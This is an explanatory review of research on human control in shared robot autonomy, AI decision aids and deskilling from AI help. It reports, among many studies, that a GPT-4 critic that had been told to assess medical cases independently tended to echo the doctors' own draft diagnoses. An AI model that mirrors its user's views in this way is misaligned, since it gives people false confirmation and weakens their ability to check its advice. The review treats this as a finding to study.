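
People felt less in control with each step towards full autonomy, and every difference between methods was significant. Performance mostly improved as autonomy increased. People succeeded more often with the new method than with direct control (p = 0.021) or blending (p = 0.0498). Full autonomy was the fastest, followed by the new method. Blending was no faster than direct control, probably because the software's confidence about the goal was too low for it to help 69% of the time. The hardest part was turning the fork to point downwards, and users had usually done that before the software began to help.

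Users felt less in control with the new method than with direct control, but they had more control over the goal because they more often got the piece they had named. Full autonomy removed both kinds of control. One participant found it the fastest and easiest method, but "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Nobody named a piece under full autonomy, so the success rate couldn't count a wrong choice as a failure.

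Even so, full autonomy succeeded slightly less often than the new method. The difference could be chance, but a plausible reason is that the camera sometimes slightly misjudged the food's position, and users who kept some control could correct the fork. The new method made this harder than it should have been, because it kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place. A user who saw the error met the knowledge condition for control but had too little power to act on what she knew.

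Users ranked the new method above blending (p = 0.006), though in the simpler task they had tended to prefer blending. People may accept a weaker feeling of control when a task is hard enough, just as they rely more on AI advice when a decision feels hard. But the two experiments also differed in their robots and participants, so difficulty may not be the reason.

People also judged failures differently when they shared control. Of the eight people who had a failed attempt under full autonomy, five criticised the algorithm. When people had some control over the movement, they did not blame the system even for errors the algorithm had made, such as misaligning the fork. Sharing control may lead people to overlook a machine's mistakes or take responsibility for them.

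### Losing the feeling of steering

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University measured the effect of the machine's share of control directly in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*. They asked 24 people to guide a robot arm to a small can. Each person made five pairs of attempts without knowing the machine's share. The second attempts used shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, in random order. After each of these, people rated statements such as whether the arm moved "as if it was obeying my will".

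Sense of agency fell on all four statements as the machine's share of control rose. The arm also took shorter routes when the machine had a larger share. Across the 120 ratings, people who felt more in control tended to have taken a longer route (r = 0.52). The machine's share affected both, so this correlation doesn't mean that feeling in control makes people steer badly. The calculation also treats each person's five ratings as if they came from five people, which makes the relationship look more certain than it is.

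Users felt less in control partly because they had less control. The software blended its input with the user's only for the direction of movement. The joystick set the speed, so the arm didn't move unless the user pushed the joystick. When the software's share was 100%, the user could stop the arm but not steer it, because it headed for the can whichever way she pushed.

Her control over the goal is harder to judge, because there was only one can and she had been asked to grasp it, so the machine always had the right goal. The experiment therefore shows that people notice when they lose control over the movement, even if the machine is helping them reach their goal. It doesn't show how they would react to strong help towards the wrong object.

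Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could monitor part of the user's sense of agency by measuring the angle between the user's command and the command it carries out. In the example with the cup and the bottle, this angle is about 10 degrees if the software infers the cup and 56 degrees if it infers the bottle, although the machine's share is 60% both times. If people notice the angle rather than the machine's share, correct help should reduce their sense of control much less than incorrect help does. In the experiment, the sense of agency was weaker at larger angles, but the machine's share was also larger, so the data can't separate the effects of the two.

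More automation sometimes strengthens people's feeling of control, as it did in four studies that Collier and colleagues cite. In one, by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura, people knew they were being assisted but still credited themselves with the improvement that came from the assistance. People can therefore feel more control than they have, as well as less, so a designer who relied only on users' ratings could miss a real loss of control.

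### Stepping in only when every goal benefits

A machine can also give strong help at some moments and none at others. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a "copilot" that replaces the user's command only if its own would be better for every goal the user might have.

The copilot is a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators. It learned from the actions of an expert program, with all information about the program's goals removed. When the user gives a command, the copilot adds random noise to it and then removes the noise in a way that moves the command towards what an expert might do. Earlier systems sent this altered command to the device every time. McMahan and colleagues added a test that decides whether to use it:

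A = average over all goals g of sign[Q(copilot's command, g) − Q(user's command, g)]

Q estimates how well things will turn out if an expert takes over after this command and pursues goal g. Higher values of Q are better, unlike the costs in Javdani and colleagues' method. The sign is +1 if the copilot's command is better for that goal and −1 if the user's is better. The copilot steps in only if A = 1.

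If the user pushes the robot's hand backwards, away from both the cup and the bottle, the copilot steps in because it can offer a command that is better for both goals. If she pushes left, the copilot might have a better command for reaching the bottle, but hers is better for the cup. The average is 0, so the copilot leaves her command unchanged. The copilot doesn't need to identify which object she wants, and it can't choose between them for her.

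Eight people tried this in Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The flags appeared in one of nine places, and the copilot wasn't told which. People made 90 attempts with each method, in blocks of 30, without knowing which method they were using:

| | No help | Constant help | Selective help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed between the flags | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
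| Landed somewhere else | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| Crashed or flew away | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |

Constant help prevented most crashes, but in more than a quarter of attempts the craft landed in the wrong place or never landed. With selective help, these failures almost disappeared, though there were a few more crashes. Constant help therefore seems to have reduced people's actual control over where they landed, and selective help restored most of it.

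People also felt more in control with selective help than with constant help (p < 0.01). Someone who keeps crashing may not feel in control even when flying alone, so McMahan and colleagues also asked how much people thought their inputs affected the craft's path. These ratings were about as high with selective help as with no help, and higher than with constant help (p < 0.01). In this game, help that raised success from 14% to 92% did little or nothing to reduce people's feeling that they were flying the craft.

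Constant help hurt skilled simulated users even more. In a simulation of a two-jointed arm, an expert program reached 18.8 targets a minute both by itself and with selective help, but none with constant help. A program that often made random movements improved from 1.6 targets a minute to 3.3 with selective help.

This isn't complementarity, at least in Lunar Lander, because an expert program that was told where to land succeeded every time. The copilot lacked only knowledge of the goal, which the people supplied. That is a good reason to protect the user's choice of goal even where the machine is much better at steering.

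The rule protects the user's control only when she is pursuing a goal on the designer's list. If she pushes the hand backwards to make room for a plate, which isn't a listed goal, the copilot will override her because her command looks bad for both the cup and the bottle. She then has no control over the movement until her command no longer looks bad for every listed goal. The designer could add more goals, but the copilot would then step in less often, because a command is less likely to be bad for all of them. In the arm simulation, selective help became slightly less effective as the number of possible goals grew.

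It also depends on good estimates of Q. McMahan and colleagues got theirs by training the expert program in a simulator, which is harder to do for a kitchen than for a video game.

### Moving blocks with brain signals

Brandon McMahan and Jonathan Kao, who worked on this copilot, also worked on a test in which people steered a robot arm with brain signals, recorded through the scalp by a cap. These signals are noisy, so steering with them is very hard. One program translated the signals into movements, and an AI copilot with a camera inferred what the person was trying to do and helped them do it.

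*AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), an announcement from UCLA's Samueli engineering school, describes a study in which people moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for half a second, and used a robot arm to move four blocks to set positions. Three of the four participants had no motor impairment, and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down. All four were faster with the AI copilot. The paralysed man couldn't complete the block task without it, but finished in about six and a half minutes with it.

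*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, reports that the copilot let the paralysed man reach 3.9 times as many cursor targets in a given time, and the other participants 2.1 times as many. With help, he succeeded at the block task 93% of the time.

These results fit the idea that AI helps most where people do worst alone. The block task is an extreme case, because unaided performance was zero and any success counted as a gain. The cursor result is less clear, because a 3.9-fold improvement on a low rate can mean fewer extra targets than a 2.1-fold improvement on a high one. With only one paralysed participant, the study also can't show whether his larger gain was related to his paralysis. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), bioengineer Eduardo Fernández calls the study preliminary and points out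 that the tasks weren't designed to resemble daily life.

Fernández also says that the AI helps "without taking control away from the user". In one sense that must be true of the block task, since the man couldn't move the blocks to specified positions without the copilot and so had little control to lose. But the time and success rate don't show how much of each movement came from him, or whether he could have redirected the arm if the copilot had inferred the wrong block. They also measure what he could achieve, which may differ from how much in control he felt.

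### Who adjusts the help?

If people differ in how much help they want, they could choose the amount themselves. In another part of the Carnegie Mellon study, people could turn a dial to set the machine's share of control while they picked up a bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The average share was about 50% in 54% of the 192 attempts, about 100% in 20%, and zero in 5%. But the dial started at 50%, and people left it alone during two-thirds of the attempts. Many may have accepted the starting value because adjusting it while steering was too much trouble.

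Given the choice, people may also give up performance for control. Collier and colleagues describe an experiment by Gopinath, Jain and Argall in which users adjusted how a robot combined their commands with its own. They chose settings that didn't perform best, even after trying the one that did. In a study by Kim and colleagues, people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks. Full autonomy took less effort, but at the end, average satisfaction was higher with manual control. That study is especially relevant because most of these experiments used able-bodied people, and Collier and colleagues warn that people with disabilities may experience agency differently.

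The robot can also adjust the help itself. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) drops the assumption that every user steers as if the robot weren't there. Its software starts with a set of possible users. The simplest user ignores the robot. The robot makes its best response to that user, a more sophisticated user makes their best response to that robot, and so on for a few more steps.

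While the device moves, the software compares its path with the path each possible user would have produced, giving recent movements more weight. It then chooses the command that works best on average across these users, much as Javdani and colleagues' method does across possible goals. This could help with the differences seen in the grasping study, where some people let the robot do the work and others pushed against it.

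So far, Ascencio Trejo and colleagues have tested the method only in simulations, where it did better on the robot's objective than responding to the single most likely type of user. No people took part, so the tests couldn't measure whether users felt in control. The simulations also can't show whether a real user would keep actual control, because every possible user in the set wants the same outcome as the robot. If a user pushed back because she wanted a different object, the robot would treat her as whichever of these cooperative users she most resembled.

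## Which forms of decision support help without deciding for the person?

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice leaves the whole decision to them and reduces overreliance, but they then seem to use good advice slightly less. Having the AI narrow the options to a short list has let people do better than either they or the AI did alone, but they can't choose anything the list leaves out. There is less evidence on assistants that act over many steps, where asking for approval too often can leave a person with less control.

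| Design | What the person decides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Everything | Effort, and some good advice goes unused |
| Narrowed options | Which of the listed options to pick | The right answer may not be on the list |
| Support matched to the task | Everything | Someone has to test each task separately |
| AI criticism of a draft | Everything | The AI may drift towards the draft |

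### Answering before seeing the AI's view

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice. In the first, people gave their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation and could change their answer. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

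The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. These are the shares of people who picked the right ingredient:

| | No AI | Advice at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

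Making people think first more than tripled their accuracy on meals where the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse on these meals than people without AI. Accuracy over all meals was about the same, which implies that thinking first made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right (about 67%, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately). The last column combines all three designs. Their results did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a delay or a button.

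People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An organisation that chose the design its staff liked best could therefore end up with the one that reduces overreliance least.

A later experiment looks more favourable. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles, one of them the bat-and-ball problem. People scored 33% without AI, 49% with ChatGPT available from the start, and 67% if they could answer first and then use ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's answers were always right, so the experiment couldn't detect overreliance. Those who could answer first also used about twice as many ready-made prompts, and may have done better because they consulted ChatGPT more.

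People who answer before seeing an AI's advice can still leave a lot of good advice unused on hard cases. In Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues' *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), 53 doctors listed up to three diagnoses for difficult kidney cases, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their lists. The right diagnosis was on 25.4% of their lists before the suggestion and 57.5% after it. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. When a doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the doctor corrected the error in only 85 of 178 cases.

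Only one of 69 right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so wrong suggestions probably did harm more often than 1 in 69 times. The rise from 25.4% exaggerates the benefit, because a separate group of doctors without AI scored 37.2%. Doctors who knew that a suggestion was coming may have put less effort into their first answer, though the gap could also be chance. No group saw GPT-5's suggestion straight away, so the trial can't show whether answering first made any difference.

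### Narrowing the options

In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed a system that gives people a list of possible answers and requires them to choose from it, so it doesn't depend on people knowing when to trust the AI.

To build the list, the AI first gives every possible answer a score between 0 and 1. The designer then takes some cases with known answers and looks at the score the AI gave the right answer in each. Suppose there are nine pictures, and these scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05. If the designer wants the list to contain the right answer at least 80% of the time, the cut-off is the eighth-highest score, 0.25. (The position is 80% of 9 + 1, and the extra 1 corrects for the small sample.) The list for a new picture contains every answer that scores at least 0.25:

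| | Cat | Dog | Bear | Other animals | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Cat |
| Blurred picture | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Cat, dog |

The 80% is an average over cases like those the designer used. The list may miss the right answer more often on hard cases and less often on easy ones.

A shorter list is easier to choose from but more likely to leave out the right answer. If the list contains the right answer 95% of the time, and people then pick it 92% of the time, they are right in about 87% of cases. The designer has to find the best balance by testing different cut-offs with real people.

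Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people and 1,200 of the distorted photographs from Steyvers and colleagues. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the AI 84.8%. Some participants had to choose from the list, while others could also click "Other" and give a different answer. Across the range of cut-offs that worked well, those who had to choose from the list were more accurate. Letting people go outside the list led to more wrong answers when the list contained the right one than right answers when it didn't.

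Shorter lists also helped on hard photographs, provided the right answer was on them. On the easiest ones, people were nearly always right anyway.

The approach can also work over a series of decisions. In Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues' *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 people played a game about fighting a forest fire on a 10×10 grid. At each step they chose one burning square to put out, and the AI blocked the squares it rated much worse than the best one. With the best setting, people did 29.65% better than people playing alone and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. This counts as complementarity, even though the AI was much better at the game than unaided people. The lead over the AI is small, and some of it may be luck, because the researchers chose the best setting using the same games in which they measured the lead. However,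 people also beat the AI with several other settings.

### Does a shorter list take away control?

Restricting a doctor to the AI's list takes control away from her, if control includes the ability to refuse. If she suspects a disease that isn't on the list, she has to give an answer she believes is wrong. She has the most freedom when the AI rates several answers as plausible. When it is confident, the list can shrink to one item, as for the clear picture above, and she makes no decision at all, even if the AI is wrong.

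Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez measure part of this loss in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024). They say a system does harm when it causes a person who would have been right alone to be wrong. Suppose a doctor would get 76 of 100 cases right alone. If the lists leave out the right answer in five cases, including two she would have got right, the system does harm in those two cases, even if it raises her total to 87.

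A designer can set a limit on this harm, but tests on data from two human studies showed a trade-off between harm and accuracy. Using people's unaided answers to estimate the harm also requires assuming that anyone who can find the right answer on a long list could find it on a shorter one. That is plausible, but nobody can check it directly, because a person can't see the same question for the first time with both lists.

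*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a system can make people more accurate by giving them less control. Three answers have a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of being right. People often confuse the first with the other two, but never confuse the second and third with each other. They are right 49% of the time when they see all three answers and 60% of the time when the system hides the first, so the most accurate list leaves out the answer most likely to be right. With that list, people are wrong whenever the hidden answer is right, including in about 13 cases in 100 that they would have got right with the full list.

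Few doctors would accept a system that hid the most likely diagnosis to avoid confusing them. The strict version would also be hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to override high-risk systems. An "Other" button would restore that ability, with some loss of accuracy.

The researchers defend the restriction by noting that automated systems in aircraft already prevent pilots from taking certain actions. The comparison works best for options that are almost never right and is weaker for a diagnosis that the AI merely rates as unlikely.

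### Matching the support to the task

A designer can also leave every option open and change what people see alongside the AI's answer. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments with LSAT questions and visual puzzles, where the AI was right 60% of the time, people's accuracy depended on both the support and the task:

| What people saw | LSAT questions | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and a written explanation by AI | 72.5% | No significant difference between any of these |
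| AI's answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | Not tested |
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | No significant difference |
| AI's answer and its probability for each option | 47.0% | 60.5%, the highest score |

On the LSAT, people who read the AI's explanations did better than the AI alone and better than people with any other form of support. They agreed with 89.2% of its right answers, compared with 62.5% for people who saw only its answers. They also corrected more of its errors, so they weren't just agreeing with it more often.

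The probabilities may have failed on the LSAT because the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. On the puzzles, they were more spread out, which gave people some reason to doubt the AI.

This design takes nothing away from the person, but an organisation must run a trial for each task, and perhaps another when the AI changes. Both tasks were hard and the groups were small, so the comparison supports running such trials more strongly than it supports any particular rule about explanations.

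*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why those trials need separate results for right and wrong advice. The AI in its experiment was right 75% of the time. Different forms of advice changed how often people agreed with the AI, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. For every 10-point rise in how often people accepted right advice, the rate at which they rejected wrong advice fell by about 8.8 points. Overall accuracy would still rise by about 5 points, because most of the advice was right. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy might therefore think people had become better at judging the advice.

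### Asking the AI to criticise a draft

An AI can also comment on an answer the person has already written. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 70 American doctors and six cases based on real patients. One group of 43 doctors first wrote down their diagnoses, evidence and next steps, using ordinary reference sources. They then gave the case and their draft to a version of GPT-4 instructed to assess the case independently, list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and criticise both views. The doctor could revise the draft or leave it unchanged.

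Graders gave the drafts an average of 75% and the final answers 82%. Another 27 doctors, who used the AI from the start, scored 85%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The differences between 82%, 85% and 87% could be due to chance.

For the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the doctor saw the AI's comments. But writing a draft first had no visible benefit for accuracy, since doctors who used the AI from the start did 8.9% better on these parts (p = 0.026).

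One reason may be that the doctors' drafts influenced the AI, which was supposed to make its diagnoses independently. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's diagnoses with the doctors' drafts in a sample of 58 cases. All three of a doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's answer in 48% of cases when the AI had seen the draft, and in 3% when it hadn't. A doctor who wants a second opinion may therefore get her own repeated back, in which case the AI's agreement is only weak evidence that she is right. One remedy would be to have the AI finish its assessment before it receives the draft.

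The AI reduced the number of very poor scores, which suggests that criticism helps on cases a doctor finds hard. But the scores before and after came from the same doctors, so some answers might have improved on a second look anyway. The trial also can't isolate the effect of the criticism, because the doctors who used the AI from the start could ask for criticism too, and they worked in a different order. An earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary chatbot found no significant benefit, but 32% of its doctors were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% in this trial.

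### Assistants that act over many steps

An assistant that plans a trip or writes a program makes many small decisions before the user sees a result. The user can't judge every decision, so the designer has to choose when to involve them. The main opportunities are when the user and the assistant agree on a plan, when the assistant is about to do something consequential, and when it lacks information about what the user wants.

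A plan lets the person change the direction before the work begins, when changes take little effort, but they may approve it without thinking about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. Some people review an AI's plan and draft and then click "Proceed", while others must first respond to a prompt about the plan's assumptions, a "what if" prompt, or both. This applies the idea behind answering first to a series of actions.

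People may approve an AI's work without checking it carefully. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), a study of software engineers using coding agents, found few instances in which the engineers analysed or evaluated what the agent had done. They focused on cases where everything goes as intended and seemed to leave unusual cases to the agent.

Asking permission more often doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose an assistant takes 200 steps, five of them harmful, and its user has the patience to examine 20 requests properly. If it asks about every step and she examines 20 at random, she has about a 41% chance of seeing any of the harmful steps. If it asks only about the 20 riskiest steps, and these include four of the harmful ones, she can stop all four. Fewer requests give her more control here, as long as the assistant can tell which steps are risky.

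Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, discuss this problem using the example of an assistant that organises somebody's week. The assistant might reasonably move a routine appointment without asking, but not cancel an important meeting. They note that repeated requests become a burden, and that passing a decision to a person doesn't help if she lacks the time, context or expertise to make it. They also suggest letting users limit an agent's resources, tools and scope in advance. For instance, a user could set a spending limit once instead of approving each purchase.

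Questions about an unclear task involve a similar calculation. In its simplest form, an assistant should ask when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that its best guess is wrong, L is the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and c is the cost of interrupting the user. If there is a 10% chance that she minds moving an appointment, and moving it back would take five minutes, asking saves half a minute on average. That isn't worth a one-minute interruption. If there is the same chance that she would object to cancelling a meeting that took three hours to arrange, asking saves 18 minutes.

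The rule assumes that a question gets a useful answer and that the assistant has a good estimate of p. The estimate is most likely to fail in unusual tasks, where an assistant may misread a request and still be confident. The same weakness limits confidence-based routing. Requiring the assistant to ask permission before consequential steps is a useful safeguard here because the requirement can depend on what the action would do, regardless of how sure the assistant is.

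### Keeping the user's options open

Myers, Ellis and colleagues propose training assistants to keep the user's options open, so that the assistants can help without guessing her goal. The idea draws on empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens later. When every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can bring about.

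Suppose a box blocks a corridor, so a woman in a wheelchair can reach only one room. Her empowerment, here the base-2 logarithm of the number of rooms she can reach, is log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0. If a robot moves the box and she can reach four rooms, her empowerment rises to log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2. The robot has helped her whichever room she wants, and she still chooses where to go. McMahan and colleagues' copilot also doesn't choose a goal for the user, but it needs a list of the user's possible goals.

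The main objection is that people don't always want more options. Someone who asks an assistant to book a flight wants it to rule out the other flights, and an assistant trained only to keep options open would have a reason not to buy the ticket. Someone trying to stop gambling may want help making betting harder. Extra options can also make a decision worse. In the photograph experiment, people did better with shorter lists as long as the right answer was on them.

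Counting outcomes also treats them all as equally valuable. Access to three more storerooms would add more to the woman's score than access to the one bathroom. To correct for this, the robot would have to guess at what she wants, which the method is meant to avoid. Keeping her options open therefore makes more sense as a default while her goal is unclear than as a reason to hold back once she has given an instruction.

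## Does help on hard tasks weaken people's ability to work without it?

It can, at least in the minutes after people lose the help. In a 2026 trial with fraction problems, people who had been using AI solved fewer alone than people who had never had it. The effect was weaker or absent in other experiments, and two studies of doctors had conflicting results.

Skill matters for control because a person who can no longer do a task often can't judge an AI's answer to it. A loan officer who has stopped working through applications herself can still overrule the credit score, but she may not know when she should. In *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, Cline (2026) describes the same problem for beginners. An experienced lawyer once left out an important ruling herself, so she notices when an AI-written memo does the same. A junior who has only reviewed AI drafts hasn't had that experience.

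The loss matters less where checking is much easier than doing, as in the mazes with a drawn path.

### Fractions, and giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in all. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, and about half could use GPT-5 on the first 12. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so typing "answer?" would get one. They then removed the AI without warning, and everyone worked on the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

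The second experiment repeated this with 667 people, and the third used reading questions with 201. After exclusions, the results on the last three problems were:

| | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
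| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment (p = 0.24).

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. If those 43 had been included and had solved about one in ten of the final problems, the two groups would have scored about the same. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6.

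People can often solve an easy problem before they feel any urge to skip it, so it is reasonable to infer that those who have become less willing to struggle will lose most on hard problems. Those are also the problems where people lean on AI most. However, Liu and colleagues didn't report whether the loss was larger on harder test problems. Extra skipping also accounts for at most about half of the lost answers in each experiment. The rest came from people who tried and got the problem wrong.

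In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. The groups had scored about the same on three easy problems beforehand. But people chose how to use the AI, and the 37 who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Neither group had used AI, so the gap must come from chance or from differences between people who ignore an available assistant and people in general. Chance or differences between people could also explain some of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

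Each experiment took about 15 minutes, and the test followed immediately. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder. A simpler possibility is that people were annoyed at losing the assistant and had no financial reason to keep trying.

### Puzzles with a price on help

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) paid people for correct answers and charged them for help. The 124 people in the analysis put six objects in order by following five logical rules. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could buy help, then alone again. Each request showed the correct position of one object, without an explanation, and cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points. A solved puzzle earned one point, so at the higher price, buying the five positions that give away the whole solution cost 0.9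 points.

People asked for help about twice as often at the lower price (6.7 requests versus 3.3), though the evidence for even that difference is weak by the usual standards. Every group got faster with practice. Between the first and last phases, people without AI gained 1.95 correct objects per minute, those with expensive help 1.66, and those with cheap help 1.32. The difference between cheap help and no AI was significant only at a lenient threshold (one-sided p < 0.10).

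Accuracy in the last phase was practically the same in all three groups, but people who had previously had cheap help were slower. They took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had had no help and 87 for people who had paid more for help.

Wu and colleagues then looked at how long people thought before first asking for help. Each additional minute, out of the 20, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. The number of requests did not predict performance once they accounted for initial ability. Trying a problem first may therefore matter more than how often people ask for help, which would be an argument for having people answer before they see the AI's advice. But the estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, and the researchers did not assign anyone to think for longer.

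### A coach for one game

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) found that AI help greatly improved people's play while they had it but had no clear effect afterwards. People who weren't skilled at the board game Othello played the end of one game, then two similar endings without AI. During the first ending, 111 people could talk to GPT-5.5, and another 100 had no AI. The model had access to the best next move and was instructed to coach players, but it would give the move to anyone who asked.

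People who had help finished with 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without it. In the two later games, the helped group had 0.25 more discs per game than people who had never had help, with an interval from −0.58 to 1.09. This interval rules out a large average loss or gain.

People who more often explained their thinking to the AI tended to do better alone later (a correlation of 0.36). People who more often asked it for the move tended to do worse alone (−0.22), although asking was associated with higher scores during the assisted game. One player, who sent "where?!" and then "now?" four times, won the assisted game with 33 discs but averaged 24 alone. Another explained that a certain square would win the most pieces, and the AI pointed out that it would also give away a corner. The player replied that they hadn't realised diagonals counted. This player averaged 36 discs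 alone, tied for the best result in the study.

Stating a reason may help people learn because it gives the AI a misunderstanding to correct. People who state reasons may also have already been paying closer attention to the board. Li and colleagues found that a few measures of skill from before the AI appeared didn't explain the pattern, but these measures were poor predictors of how anyone played.

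In this study, people who scored higher with the AI tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31), so assisted scores were a misleading guide to skill. After playing alone, people who had used AI rated their own success higher than those who hadn't, although the two groups had played about equally well.

### Why the results differ

The harm was clearest where the AI gave complete answers to many problems in a row. In the fraction experiments, people without AI practised on every problem and saw the solution whenever they made a mistake. People who copied the AI's answers got much less practice, so they could fall behind without losing any skill. In Othello, people without AI played only one game before the test, so those with AI had less practice to miss. The AI also often explained a principle as well as naming a move.

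The experiments differed in their incentives too. When Wu and colleagues paid for correct answers, earlier help made people slower but no less accurate. Some of the drop in performance on fractions may therefore have come from people being less willing to try. These explanations are guesses, because the experiments also used different tasks and participants.

### Doctors on the days without AI

The best-known evidence from skilled work concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths on some days and not others. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before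 AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after (p = 0.009). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

A change in patients might explain the decline. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme during the study, and the centres used the free time to see people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything that differed.

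The study's data give another reason for doubt. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. If doctors had lost skill and the AI had made up for it, the assisted rate should have stayed near 28.4%. A fall in both the assisted and unassisted rates fits a change in patients better, although it would also fit doctors becoming less attentive whether or not they were using the AI.

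In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
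| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

This is less reassuring than it looks. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months more practice on average by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did very few examinations in that phase. The study left out the smallest growths.

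### Programmers who can stop the AI but can't find the bug

AI help may pose the greatest risk to the skill programmers need to check AI's work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Anthropic, the AI company that published the trial, reports that those with AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others scored 67% (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on finding and explaining faults in code. The AI group wasn't significantly faster.

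Developers without AI ran into more errors, which seems to have helped them understand the library, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. The trial measured a failure to learn something new, so it can't show whether AI erodes what programmers already know.

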